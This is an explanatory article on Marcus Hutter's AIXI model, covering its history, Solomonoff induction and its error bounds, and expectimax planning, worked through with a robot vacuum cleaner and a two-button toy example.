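# AIXI: Hutter's mathematical model of a reward-maximising general intelligence

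## What AIXI is and where it came from

AIXI is a mathematical model of an artificial agent that acts in a world it does not know in advance. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and it chooses its actions to maximise the total. It predicts the results of an action by considering every world that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so AIXI serves as a definition and cannot be built as it stands. It is useful because one equation specifies exactly what it does in every situation, and its only aim is to maximise a reward that comes from outside. Researchers can therefore reason about a general intelligence without bringing in assumptions from human psychology.

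### The loop of action and percept

At each step, a robot vacuum cleaner's control program sends the motors a command to go forward, left, right or back to the dock. This command is the action. The program then receives an observation, which consists of the bump sensor and camera readings, and a reward, which is a number such as the grams of dust that reached the bin since the last command. The observation and reward together form the percept, after which the next step begins. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the same cycle with a limb movement as the action and a camera image as the observation.

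Everything outside the control program belongs to the environment, including the floor, the furniture, the cat and the owner. The machine's own wheels and battery belong to it too, because the control program interacts with them only through commands and readings. In the model, the environment is a process that turns actions into percepts. It may be deterministic, so that the same actions always produce the same percepts, or it may involve chance. The reward also comes from the environment, not from the agent.

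The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. "Turn right after a bump on the left" uses only the latest entry, while "Stay out of the bedroom at night, because the cat attacked there three nights running" uses more of the record. AIXI's policy can use the entire history.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's (2003) introduction to the theory, describes the agent and environment more formally as two computing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. This separation between agent and environment is a modelling choice, and several of the later disputes about AIXI start from it.

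The agent maximises the sum of its rewards up to its horizon, which is the number of future steps it counts. A vacuum cleaner that maximised only the dust collected in the next step would never cross a clean hallway to reach a dirty bedroom. Hutter gives the example of an agent that plays a series of chess games and whose only reward is a 1 for each win. If it looked only one move ahead, it would play very badly, even if it received finer rewards for the pieces on the board.

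Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards in this way. Its usual methods work well when the agent keeps returning to a manageable number of situations, or when some technique for generalising makes that number small. Hutter wanted an agent for which neither condition holds. He had in mind a lifetime of about 2³² steps (roughly four billion), with a typical exchange of about 2¹⁶ bits, which allows some 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pairs of action and percept. Hardly anything in such a life happens twice in exactly the same form. AIXI therefore treats its complete history as its situation, so no situation ever recurs.

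### Programs and their length

A Turing machine, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine, which serves as the program. A laptop with unlimited memory would be universal, and in practice one can think of a universal Turing machine as a programming language.

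Something is computable if a single program can produce every part of it, each in a finite time. The digits of π are computable, although they never end. Some well-defined things are not computable. For example, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program it is given, whether that program will ever stop.

A deterministic environment is computable if some program can take the actions so far and output the next percept. If the environment involves chance, the program must instead output the probabilities. AIXI's only substantial assumption about the world is that the environment is computable. Hutter (2005), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, holds that modern physics gives strong evidence for this, at least for the aspects of the world that matter. The assumption is very weak by ordinary standards, since the agent must still learn the layout of the flat, the habits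 of the cat and the laws of motion.

Programs have lengths, counted in bits, and length gives a way to measure simplicity. Write *U* for the universal machine on which the programs run (the reference machine), *p* for a program and ℓ(*p*) for its length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *x* is then

$$K(x) := \min_{p}\,\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

or, in words, the length of the shortest program that makes *U* print *x*. A string of one million ones has a low complexity, because a very short program prints it. A record of one million coin tosses almost always has a high one, since the shortest program has to contain more or less the whole record. Counting shows why. There are too few short programs to go round: fewer than one string in a thousand, among strings of any given length, has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

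The figure depends on the reference machine. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator goes in front of it, and the translator's length does not depend on *x*. The figures from any two reference machines therefore differ by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for a million-symbol string, but for a very short one the choice of machine can largely determine the figure.

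### The equation

With these pieces in place the whole of AIXI fits on one line. In the notation of Hutter's 2012 overview, the action at step *k* is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for action, observation and reward, *k* is the current step and *m* is the agent's last step. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

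The letter *q* stands for a program that might be the environment, and AIXI gives it a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and an 11-bit program has half that.

The condition under the last sum restricts it to programs that, when *U* runs them on the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, print exactly the percepts *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ. The percepts before step *k* have already happened, so a program that gets any of them wrong is permanently excluded. AIXI learns only through this elimination. The percepts from step *k* onwards are hypothetical, and the sum gives each possible future its own total weight.

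The sum in square brackets is the reward the agent would collect along one such future. It starts at *r*ₖ because no action can change past rewards.

The signs on the left alternate between max and Σ because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose again. Each Σ sums over the percepts that might come next, and each max takes the value of the best action at that point. The outermost sign is "arg max" because it has to give the action with the highest value, rather than the value itself.

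Read aloud as one sentence, the equation runs roughly as follows. Take the action that leads to the highest expected sum of rewards from now until the end, given that every later action will also be the best one available, and count as a possible world every program that reproduces the history so far, with half the weight for each additional bit of length. (Strictly, the weights do not add up to one, so the result is not quite an expected value. Hutter leaves out the divisor that would correct for past percepts because it is the same for every candidate action and cannot change which one wins.)

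The definition of AIXI leaves only four things to choose: a finite set of actions, a finite set of percepts, a reference machine and a lifetime *m*. Hutter even proposes breaking ties by taking the first candidate in dictionary order.

The equation contains no rules of chess, grammar or logic, and no separate term for curiosity or staying alive. Hutter argues that reasoning, creativity and most other marks of intelligence should emerge in AIXI wherever they help it collect reward. He adds that most of these claims have not yet been proved.

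### Two theories joined in 2000

Hutter assembled AIXI from parts that were already decades old. Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched artificial intelligence as a field, published a general theory of prediction in 1964. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence by weighing all the programs that could have produced the sequence so far. In 1965, Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The planning half goes back to Richard Bellman's 1957 work on sequential decisions, which shows how to find the best action now by working out the value of the situations it may lead to.

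Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, uses backgammon and the weather to show that decision theory and Solomonoff's theory apply to different problems. Decision theory can handle backgammon because the player knows the odds of the dice. Solomonoff's theory can handle the weather, even though nobody knows the odds, because a forecast does not change the weather. Neither theory can handle driving a car or playing poker against a stranger, where the odds are unknown and the agent's own actions affect what happens next.

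Hutter first wrote down the best possible agent for an environment whose probabilities, μ, the agent already knows. He called this agent AIμ and did not claim it was new. He then replaced μ with ξ, a version of Solomonoff's weighted mixture of programs that also takes actions as input, and called the result AIξ. In a footnote, he tells readers to pronounce the name "aixi" and to write it as AIXI without Greek letters.

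That footnote is in the earlier of two reports from 2000. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) set out the theory in 62 pages in April, and Hutter presented it that month at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano in Switzerland. This version uses the word "credit" where later texts use "reward". The second, much shorter report followed in December and appeared in the proceedings of the 2001 European Conference on Machine Learning. The 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, collected the definitions and proofs in 300 pages. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) then wrote a textbook for late undergraduates, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which they describe as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book. It teaches the background more gently, adds results from the intervening years, and covers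 working approximations and questions of safety.

Hutter offered AIXI as a formal statement of the general problem of artificial intelligence, which he thought the field lacked. He writes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, since a machine could search through every game, but would not do the same for driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what that problem is.

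### "The most intelligent unbiased agent possible"

He went much further in the abstract of the April report, where he promised strong arguments that AIXI is the "most intelligent unbiased agent possible". People have used the phrase to describe the model ever since. How strong the claim is depends on what "intelligent" and "unbiased" mean.

Hutter's first report contains a formal ranking of agents by intelligence. In his later version, one policy ranks at least as high as another if its expected reward under the mixture ξ is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI ranks highest because it is defined to maximise this expected reward. This result supports the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if the ranking is a good measure of intelligence, which Hutter presented in 2003 as an unproved belief.

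"Unbiased" means that AIXI favours no particular kind of environment beyond its preference for short programs. But a program's length depends on the reference machine, and Hutter counted the choice of machine among the "unimportant details". If that choice can change what AIXI does in ways that matter, "unbiased" is too generous a description.

The claim can also be read more strongly, as being about performance in the actual environment rather than a place in a ranking. Hutter calls an agent universally optimal if it can learn any learnable task and no program could learn significantly faster, measured in steps of interaction. His main claim is that AIXI meets this standard, though in 2003 he wrote only that he expects it to. On his web page for the 2005 book, he goes further and says that AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment. Taken at face value, this is hard to reconcile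 with the 2003 text, which announces a proof that no agent of this universal kind can, in general, be sure of approaching the average reward of an agent that knew its environment from the start. Hutter lists guarantees about AIXI's reward within a finite time among the core open questions about the model, and offers readers of the book between 100 and 500 euros for progress on them.

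## How AIXI forms beliefs: Solomonoff induction over environments

AIXI's beliefs come from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which a forecaster repeatedly guesses the next symbol in a sequence and then sees the answer. Hutter added actions, which hardly changes Solomonoff's formula but narrows what it guarantees.

### Learning by elimination

Suppose a sequence of zeros and ones follows one rule from a long list, but the forecaster does not know which. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, compares several ways to find the right rule. One is to predict with the first rule on the list until it gives a wrong answer, then switch to the next rule that fits everything so far. Each mistake eliminates at least one rule, so if the true rule is the millionth, the forecaster may make 999,999 mistakes before reaching it.

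Voting is much quicker. If the list has a million rules, the forecaster can predict whatever most of the surviving rules predict, so every mistake removes at least half of them. After at most 19 mistakes, only the true rule remains.

If the list of rules is infinite, equal votes would add up to an infinite total, so some rules must count for more than others. Hutter gives each rule a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most one, and counts votes by weight. The number of mistakes then grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*, where *w* is the weight of the true rule. Solomonoff used the list of all programs and based each program's weight on its length.

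### Solomonoff's prior

The programs run on a slightly special kind of universal machine, called monotone. It reads its program from left to right and writes its output from left to right, without ever going back to change a symbol. It may also run for ever, which suits a sequence with no last symbol. Write *x* for the data so far and *U*(*p*) = *x*\* for "program *p* makes *U* print something that begins with *x*". Solomonoff's prior is then

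$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum counts a program only as far as the last bit that *U* has read when it finishes printing *x*, so no program in the sum is the beginning of another. Such a set of codes is called prefix-free. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly one. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of a prefix-free set can never add up to more than one. If each bit is a fair coin toss, a code of length ℓ comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. No run of tosses can begin with two of the codes, so these probabilities add up to at most one.

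*M*(*x*) is the probability that *U* prints output that begins with *x* when fair coin tosses determine each bit of its program.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive the rule that each extra bit halves the weight from indifference, meaning that the forecaster treats 0 and 1 as equally likely at each bit of a code. Their example is a closed box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. If the first bit separates vegetables from fruit and the second separates the two fruits, the carrot gets probability 1/2 and the apple and orange get 1/4 each. A code with a separate letter for each of the three gives them 1/3 each. Indifference therefore determines the weights only once a code has been chosen, and for *M* that code is the language of the reference machine.

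Updating requires no new machinery. The probability of the next symbol *a*, given the data *x*, is

$$M(a\mid x) := \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

The numerator includes only those programs that fit *x* and also print *a* next. When *a* arrives, every program that contradicts it drops out, and the division scales up the weights of the rest by the same factor, so any two programs keep the same ratio of weights as long as both survive. Sunehag and Hutter derive this rule by requiring forecasts to be consistent over time. If the forecaster's best guess for the next few bits begins with a 1, and a 1 comes, the rest of the guess should stand.

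The data 010101 could come from a program that repeats 01 forever or from one that prints 01 three times and then only ones. The second program needs extra bits for the number three and the change of rule, so it gets less weight. The prediction therefore favours 0 but still gives 1 some probability. Hutter traces the preference for short programs to Ockham's razor, and the practice of keeping every program consistent with the data to the ancient philosopher Epicurus.

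### Chance, and the second form of the mixture

Solomonoff's sum can handle dice and noisy sensors even though every program in it is deterministic. For example, a short program of *c* bits can copy whatever follows it on the program tape to the output, so every possible record of *n* coin tosses has a program of length *c* + *n*. Together, these programs amount to a single environment, a fair coin, which has weight 2<sup>−*c*</sup> and gives each record a probability of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Whatever the record so far, half of these programs' remaining weight belongs to those that predict heads next.

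The mathematician Leonid Levin wrote the environments into the sum directly:

$$\xi(x) := \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here ν is an environment, ν(*x*) is the probability it gives to data that begin with *x*, and *K*(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The fair coin is now one term instead of an infinite family of programs. By Bayes' rule, the weight of ν after the data *x* is 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>ν(*x*)/ξ(*x*). If one environment gave the latest symbol a probability of 0.8 and another gave it 0.2, the ratio of the first's weight to the second's quadruples. If an environment gave the symbol zero probability, its weight drops to zero, as a contradicted program's does.

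The symbol 𝓜 stands for the environment class. Solomonoff studied the mixture over all computable probability distributions, but no program can list these, because no program can always determine whether another will keep producing output. Levin avoided this problem by making the class slightly larger. It contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value and never exceed it, although there may be no way to tell how close they are. A program can list all of these environments. The larger class also contains the mixture itself, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives this as one of the reasons for choosing it.

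Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, show why the sum over programs and the sum over environments agree. Any program that makes *U* print something consists of a code for some machine *T*<sub>*i*</sub>, followed by an input *p* for that machine. If *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the length of the machine's code, Solomonoff's sum splits into

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-c_i}\sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

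The inner sum is the probability that machine *T*<sub>*i*</sub> prints *x* when its input comes from coin tosses, so each machine defines an environment. Together, the machines define every environment in the class. Solomonoff's prior is therefore exactly a weighted sum of these environments, with each weight set by the length of the machine's code.

The weights in Levin's sum, 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>, may differ from these, and then the two forms agree only up to a constant factor. This is because *M* and ξ both belong to the class, and each gives every member of the class a fixed positive weight. Each is therefore always at least a fixed fraction of the other, however long the data become. Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, that any mixture over the class whose weights are positive and can themselves be approximated from below is Solomonoff's prior for some universal machine, so choosing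 the weights amounts to choosing the machine.

### Adding the actions

An environment that responds to an agent needs a second input, for the actions. Write *e*<sub>*t*</sub> for the percept at step *t*. The machine now reads the actions from an extra tape and must print *e*<sub>*t*</sub> before it reads the action that comes after. Without this rule, a percept could depend on something the agent has not yet done. The universal mixture becomes

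$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_n\mid a_1\ldots a_n):=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_n)=e_1\ldots e_n}2^{-\ell(q)}\;\stackrel{\times}{=}\;\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_n\mid a_1\ldots a_n)$$

where the cross over the second equals sign means "equal up to a constant factor". The sum over programs is the last part of the AIXI equation. From here on, ξ means this mixture, in either form.

The actions appear to the right of the bar because the mixture gives probabilities only for percepts. The agent therefore gets no evidence about the environment from choosing an action, only from the percept that follows. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, mentions an alternative that treats the actions as random too and then conditions on them. For such an agent, an action could count as evidence about the environment.

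AIXI learns as a passive forecaster does, except that its predictions also depend on its past actions. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which applies the same scheme to much smaller sets of environments, describes this dependence as the key difference from ordinary Bayesian prediction.

### Two programs and two buttons

A toy case makes the updating concrete. The agent has two buttons, L and R. Its observations never change, so the reward is the only informative part of a percept. On this toy machine only two programs print anything:

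| | Code | Weight | Reward for L | Reward for R | Share after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Program B | 10 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

A one-bit code has weight 1/2, and a two-bit code has weight 1/4. The two weights add up to 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 is the weight of codes that begin with 11, which print nothing here. Dividing each weight by 3/4 gives the shares in the last column.

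Before its first press, the agent is certain that L will pay 1/2, since the programs agree about it. For R it expects a reward of 0 with probability 2/3 and a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. Suppose it presses R and receives 1. Program A predicted 0, so A is out, and B's share becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac13\times 1}{\tfrac23\times 0+\tfrac13\times 1}=1$$

If the reward had been 0, A would have gone up to 1 and B down to 0. With either reward, the agent can tell A from B after a single press of R.

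Pressing L does not distinguish between the two programs. Both predicted 1/2, so neither is ruled out, and their shares would stay at 2/3 and 1/3 even after a thousand presses.

With the full mixture, the agent would never reach complete certainty, because the mixture includes infinitely many other programs. One behaves like B for the first nine presses and then like A, and another switches on the hundredth press. Those programs are longer, so they start with less weight, but one press of R cannot rule them out.

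### Dominance and the bound on prediction error

The guarantees of Solomonoff's theory rest on a property called dominance. Let μ be the true environment and *w*<sub>μ</sub> its weight in the mixture. Then for all data *x*,

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;w_\mu\,\mu(x)$$

The inequality holds because ξ(*x*) is a sum of non-negative terms, and the right-hand side is one of them. It means that if the true environment assigns some data a certain probability, the mixture assigns them at least a fixed fraction of that probability, however long the data become.

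It is easiest to see how much follows from this when the sequence is deterministic and a program *p* prints it. The probability that *M* gives to the first *n* symbols is the product of its predictions for each symbol in turn. Dominance keeps this product from ever falling below 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>. But each time *M* gives the true symbol a probability of only 1/2, the product halves. If the program is 100 bits long, this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence runs. In Hutter's notation,

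$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}-\log_2 M(x_t\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})\;\le\;\ell(p)$$

For environments that involve chance, the best possible forecast is the true probability, so the error has to measure the distance from μ. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{a}\big(M(a\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})-\mu(a\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1)$$

At each step, the inner sum adds the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next symbol. **E** is the average over sequences drawn from μ, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ. The proof again starts from dominance, which caps the expected value of ln(μ(*x*)/*M*(*x*)) at roughly ln(1/*w*<sub>μ</sub>), or *K*(μ) ln 2. This logarithm splits into one term per step, and on average the squared error at each step is at most that step's term.

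The sum on the left-hand side has infinitely many terms but a finite bound, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Ignoring the constant, the total for an environment that takes 1,000 bits to specify is at most about 693. On average, the squared error therefore exceeds 0.1 at no more than about 6,930 steps in an infinite sequence. Hutter adds that no other choice of weights would give a significantly better bound, and that errors proportional to *K*(μ) are unavoidable for most environments.

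In the toy case, if B is the true program and the agent presses R, the prediction for each of the two rewards is off by 2/3, so the squared errors add up to 8/9, or about 0.89. B's share is 1/3, which makes the cap ln 3, or about 1.10. If A is true, the squared errors add up to 2/9, or about 0.22, and the cap is about 0.41. The more weight an agent initially gives to simple programs, the lower the cap on its total error when the true program is simple.

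The bound limits the total error but does not specify when the errors occur. Hutter shows that at step *t* the mixture gives a wrong symbol a probability of at least about 2<sup>−*K*(*t*)</sup>, even in the most regular sequence. After 999,999 ones, a program that prints exactly that many ones and then a zero still fits the data. That program is quite short because one million is easy to describe, so the forecast is a little worse at the millionth step than at most neighbouring steps.

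### Why the probabilities do not add up to one

With an ordinary probability measure, the probabilities of all the ways *x* can continue add up to the probability of *x*. They add up to less with Solomonoff's prior, because some programs print *x* and then either halt or compute forever without printing anything more. The weight of these programs counts towards *M*(*x*) but not towards any continuation. A probability assignment that can lose some of its total in this way is called a semimeasure, and the environment class consists of semimeasures for the same reason.

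One cannot simply exclude such programs, since no program can identify them all. Wood and colleagues construct one from any program whose output begins with *x* by adding a short instruction in front that runs the program until it has printed as many symbols as *x* contains, then stops. The instruction needs only a fixed number of bits, plus a code for the length of *x*, so every program that continues past *x* has a slightly longer counterpart that stops there. After *n* symbols, the share of the weight lost at the next step is therefore at least a constant times 2<sup>−*K*(*n*)</sup>.

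*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) sets out two repairs. Solomonoff's own, called normalisation, scales up the probabilities of the possible next symbols at each step so that nothing is missing:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa):=M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{\sum_b M(xb)}$$

The other removes the contribution of every program whose output is finite. AIXI's equation uses neither. Leaving them out makes little difference to a passive forecaster in the long run, because the convergence theorem implies that the missing probability tends to zero if the true environment never stops producing percepts. It can matter more to an agent, since a future without percepts contains no rewards, and some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.

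### What the guarantee leaves out

Dominance helps only if the true environment is in the class. An environment outside the class has zero weight, so the inequality still holds but guarantees nothing. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, calls membership in the class the only strong assumption of the Bayesian set-up. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter does not consider it a serious constraint for a class that includes every computable distribution.

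There are nevertheless sequences that the mixture predicts badly forever. In one such sequence, each bit is the one to which *M* assigns the lower probability. *M* then never assigns the actual bit a probability above 1/2, and its errors keep accumulating. Producing this sequence would require the exact values of *M*, which no program can compute, so the sequence lies outside the class. AIXI is also incomputable, so worlds that contain a second AIXI need separate treatment.

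*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the convergence result for agents that also holds when the true environment is outside the class. The class must then contain another environment whose total divergence from the true one, summed over the whole history, stays bounded.

An agent can predict well without having identified the true environment. If two environments eventually assign the same probabilities to everything the agent observes, the agent cannot use the data to tell them apart, and it may never place most of its weight on the true one. Hutter regards this as harmless for a passive forecaster, and he is right, because two theories that give the same forecasts are equally useful for forecasting.

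The error bound still holds when actions are added, whatever the sequence of actions. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that an agent following its policy produces a single sequence together with its environment, and the mixture learns to predict that sequence as it would any other. The theorem does not cover histories that would have followed from different actions. This limitation is more serious for an agent than for a passive predictor, because environments that agree about the results of everything the agent does may disagree about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

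In the two-button example, suppose that B is the true program and the agent only ever presses L. It correctly predicts a reward of 1/2 every time, so its total prediction error is zero. But it still assigns probability 2/3 to R giving no reward, when R actually gives twice as much as L. *Exploration Potential* (2016) makes the general point that an agent with such beliefs learns the value of the policy it follows but might never learn the value of the best one.

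## How AIXI chooses actions: expectimax planning

An agent that only presses L will never learn what reward R gives. Whether AIXI presses R depends on the planning half of its definition, which uses its beliefs to choose actions. Computer scientists call this kind of planning expectimax because it alternates between taking an expected value and taking a maximum.

### Planning with known odds

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has two steps left. It can stay where it is and collect 3 grams of dust at each step. Or it can use the first step to drive to the hall, which collects no dust but lets it see whether the bedroom door is open. The door is open half the time. On the second step it can then collect 4 grams in the hall or try the bedroom, which yields 10 grams if the door is open and nothing if it is shut.

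The calculation starts with the last step. If the door is open, the best last action is to enter the bedroom, which is worth 10 grams, and if it is shut, the best is to clean the hall, which is worth 4. Driving to the hall is therefore worth the average of the two, 7 grams in total. Staying put is worth only 6, so the vacuum cleaner drives to the hall.

The maximum comes before the average because the machine will see the door before it has to move again. If it had to choose both moves in advance, going to the hall and then the bedroom would be worth only 5 grams on average, and staying put would be the better choice.

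A longer life needs only more layers. Write *h* for the history before step *k*, *e*<sub>*k*</sub> for the percept at that step, *r*<sub>*k*</sub> for the reward in it and *m* for the last step. If μ is the known environment, the value of the history is

$$V_k(h):=\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\big[\,r_k+V_{k+1}(h\,a_k\,e_k)\,\big]\;\mu(e_k\mid h\,a_k),\qquad V_{m+1}:=0$$

No reward remains after the last step, so the value is zero. The values at step *m* follow from this, then those at step *m* − 1, and so on back to the present. The calculation forms a tree that branches by action and then by percept, with a maximum taken over actions and a weighted average over percepts. The agent takes the action with the highest value at the root.

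### The mixture in place of the known environment

AIXI does not know μ, so it uses the universal mixture ξ in the same recursion. For an agent with three steps to live, the value at the start is

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\;\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\;\max_{a_3}\sum_{e_3}\,[\,r_1+r_2+r_3\,]\;\xi(e_1e_2e_3\mid a_1a_2a_3)$$

The probability at the end is a product of three predictions, one for each percept:

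$$\xi(e_1\mid a_1)\;\cdot\;\xi(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)\;\cdot\;\xi(e_3\mid a_1e_1a_2e_2a_3)$$

The prediction for *e*₂ depends on *a*₁ and *e*₁. On a branch where *e*₁ contradicts a program, that program contributes nothing to later predictions. Each branch therefore reflects what the agent would believe after experiencing it, and the maximum at *a*₂ picks the best action given those beliefs. This lets AIXI account for what it would learn without a separate mechanism.

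In the two-button example, both programs give a reward of 1/2 for pressing L. For pressing R, program A, which has 2/3 of the total weight, gives 0, and program B, which has the other 1/3, gives 1.

With one step left, L is worth 1/2 and R is worth 1/3, so the agent presses L.

With two steps left, pressing L first earns 1/2 and teaches nothing, so the last press is again worth 1/2 and the total is 1. If the agent presses R first, there are two branches. With probability 1/3 it receives 1, knows that B is true, presses R again and ends up with 2. With probability 2/3 it receives 0, knows that A is true, switches to L and ends up with 1/2. The average is

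$$\tfrac13\times 2+\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=1$$

so the two first moves tie. Under Hutter's dictionary-order rule the agent would press L.

With three steps left, the branch where R gives a reward is worth 3 and the branch where it does not is worth 1, which makes pressing R worth 5/3. Pressing L first gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the two-step problem, worth 1, for a total of 3/2. This is less than 5/3, so AIXI presses R.

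| Steps left | L first | R first | AIXI's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | L |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 3 | 3/2 | 5/3 | R |
| 10 | 37/6 | 19/3 | R |

Trying R lowers the expected reward for that step by 1/6, from 1/2 to 1/3. An agent that knows which program is true gets an average of 2/3 per step, while one that always presses L gets 1/2, so this knowledge adds 1/6 to the expected reward for each later step. With two steps left, the gain on the one later step exactly offsets the loss from trying R. With more than two left, trying R increases the expected total reward.

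No fixed list of three presses does better than L, L, L, which earns 3/2. R is better only because the agent can respond to what it sees. This is easier to see in a second form of AIXI, which Hutter states yields the same actions. In this form, the agent considers every policy instead of building a tree. It runs each policy against every program that fits the history and weights the total rewards by the programs' lengths. The policy "press R, then stay with R if it paid and switch to L otherwise" collects 3 against B and 1 against A, and again averages 5/3.

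### Exploration without curiosity

A long-standing problem in reinforcement learning is the trade-off between exploration (trying actions to find out what they do) and exploitation (using the actions that already seem best). Expectimax scores both kinds of action by expected reward. AIXI presses R because doing so leads to more expected reward, and information matters to AIXI only for the rewards it makes possible.

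*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI explores only where it expects the results to be useful, and that it stops once it is certain enough about its environment. A common alternative is to give the agent a bonus for novel or unpredictable observations. A vacuum cleaner with such a bonus might park in front of a television showing static, because no two pictures are the same. AIXI would leave unless it expected the static to help it find dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the agent to an ideal scientist. The comparison fits how AIXI revises its beliefs but misleads about what it would choose to investigate, since AIXI would not run an experiment whose results could not improve its later actions.

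*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* considers a case with only a few possible worlds, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10 per cent. The best agent for these beliefs must explore early in its life. If it explores at step 100 or later, any further exploration is so unlikely to help that it doesn't justify the reward the agent would give up.

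AIXI's plan can include ending exploration, which can leave it with a false belief about an action it no longer tries. How much it explores also depends heavily on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a prior that can prevent AIXI from ever taking an exploratory action.

### Whole histories and permanent mistakes

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world in terms of states. A state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, as the position on the board does in most games. The Bellman equations link the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow, and an agent can improve its estimate of a state's value each time it returns to that state.

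AIXI's recursion has the same form as the Bellman equation for a Markov decision process if each complete history counts as a state. Hutter points this out but calls the reduction artificial. Since no history recurs, AIXI has no earlier estimate to improve and must calculate each value from its mixture's predictions. But it does not have to assume that its latest observation reveals everything relevant, or that the environment's rules stay the same.

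Many results in reinforcement learning also assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can always return to states it has left, and so can recover from its mistakes. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, objects that the real world is not like this, since losing an arm is irreversible. His earlier "HeavenHell" example is an extreme case, in which the agent's first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever, and the agent cannot know in advance which action leads to which. Any agent that does well in one version of this world does as badly as possible in the version with the two actions swapped.

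The two-button world contains a trap of this kind if program A is changed so that, once the agent presses R, it gives no reward for the rest of the agent's life, whatever the agent presses afterwards. With *n* steps left, L is still worth *n*/2. Pressing R gives *n* with probability 1/3 and nothing with probability 2/3, so it is worth *n*/3. AIXI therefore never presses R, however large *n* is. Pressing R would be as informative as before, but if A is true, the agent could no longer use what it learned.

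Many practical agents follow a separate exploration rule instead. The simplest, ε-greedy, has the agent take a random action on a small fraction of its steps, and *AIXIjs* counts it among the "ugly heuristics". Such an agent eventually presses R in both worlds. In the original two-button world, this is how it finds out about R, but in the world with the trap, it then has, by its own estimate, a two-thirds chance of never earning anything again. AIXI takes that possible loss into account before it acts. How well this caution serves it depends on how accurate its beliefs are. If B is the true program, AIXI earns only half the reward it could have had at every step.

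### How far ahead to look

All of these results depend on how many future rewards the agent counts. The simplest option is a fixed lifetime *m*, as in the AIXI equation, so the number of remaining steps shrinks over time. This is correct if the designers know *m*, but usually they do not, because how long people run a system tends to depend on how well it performs.

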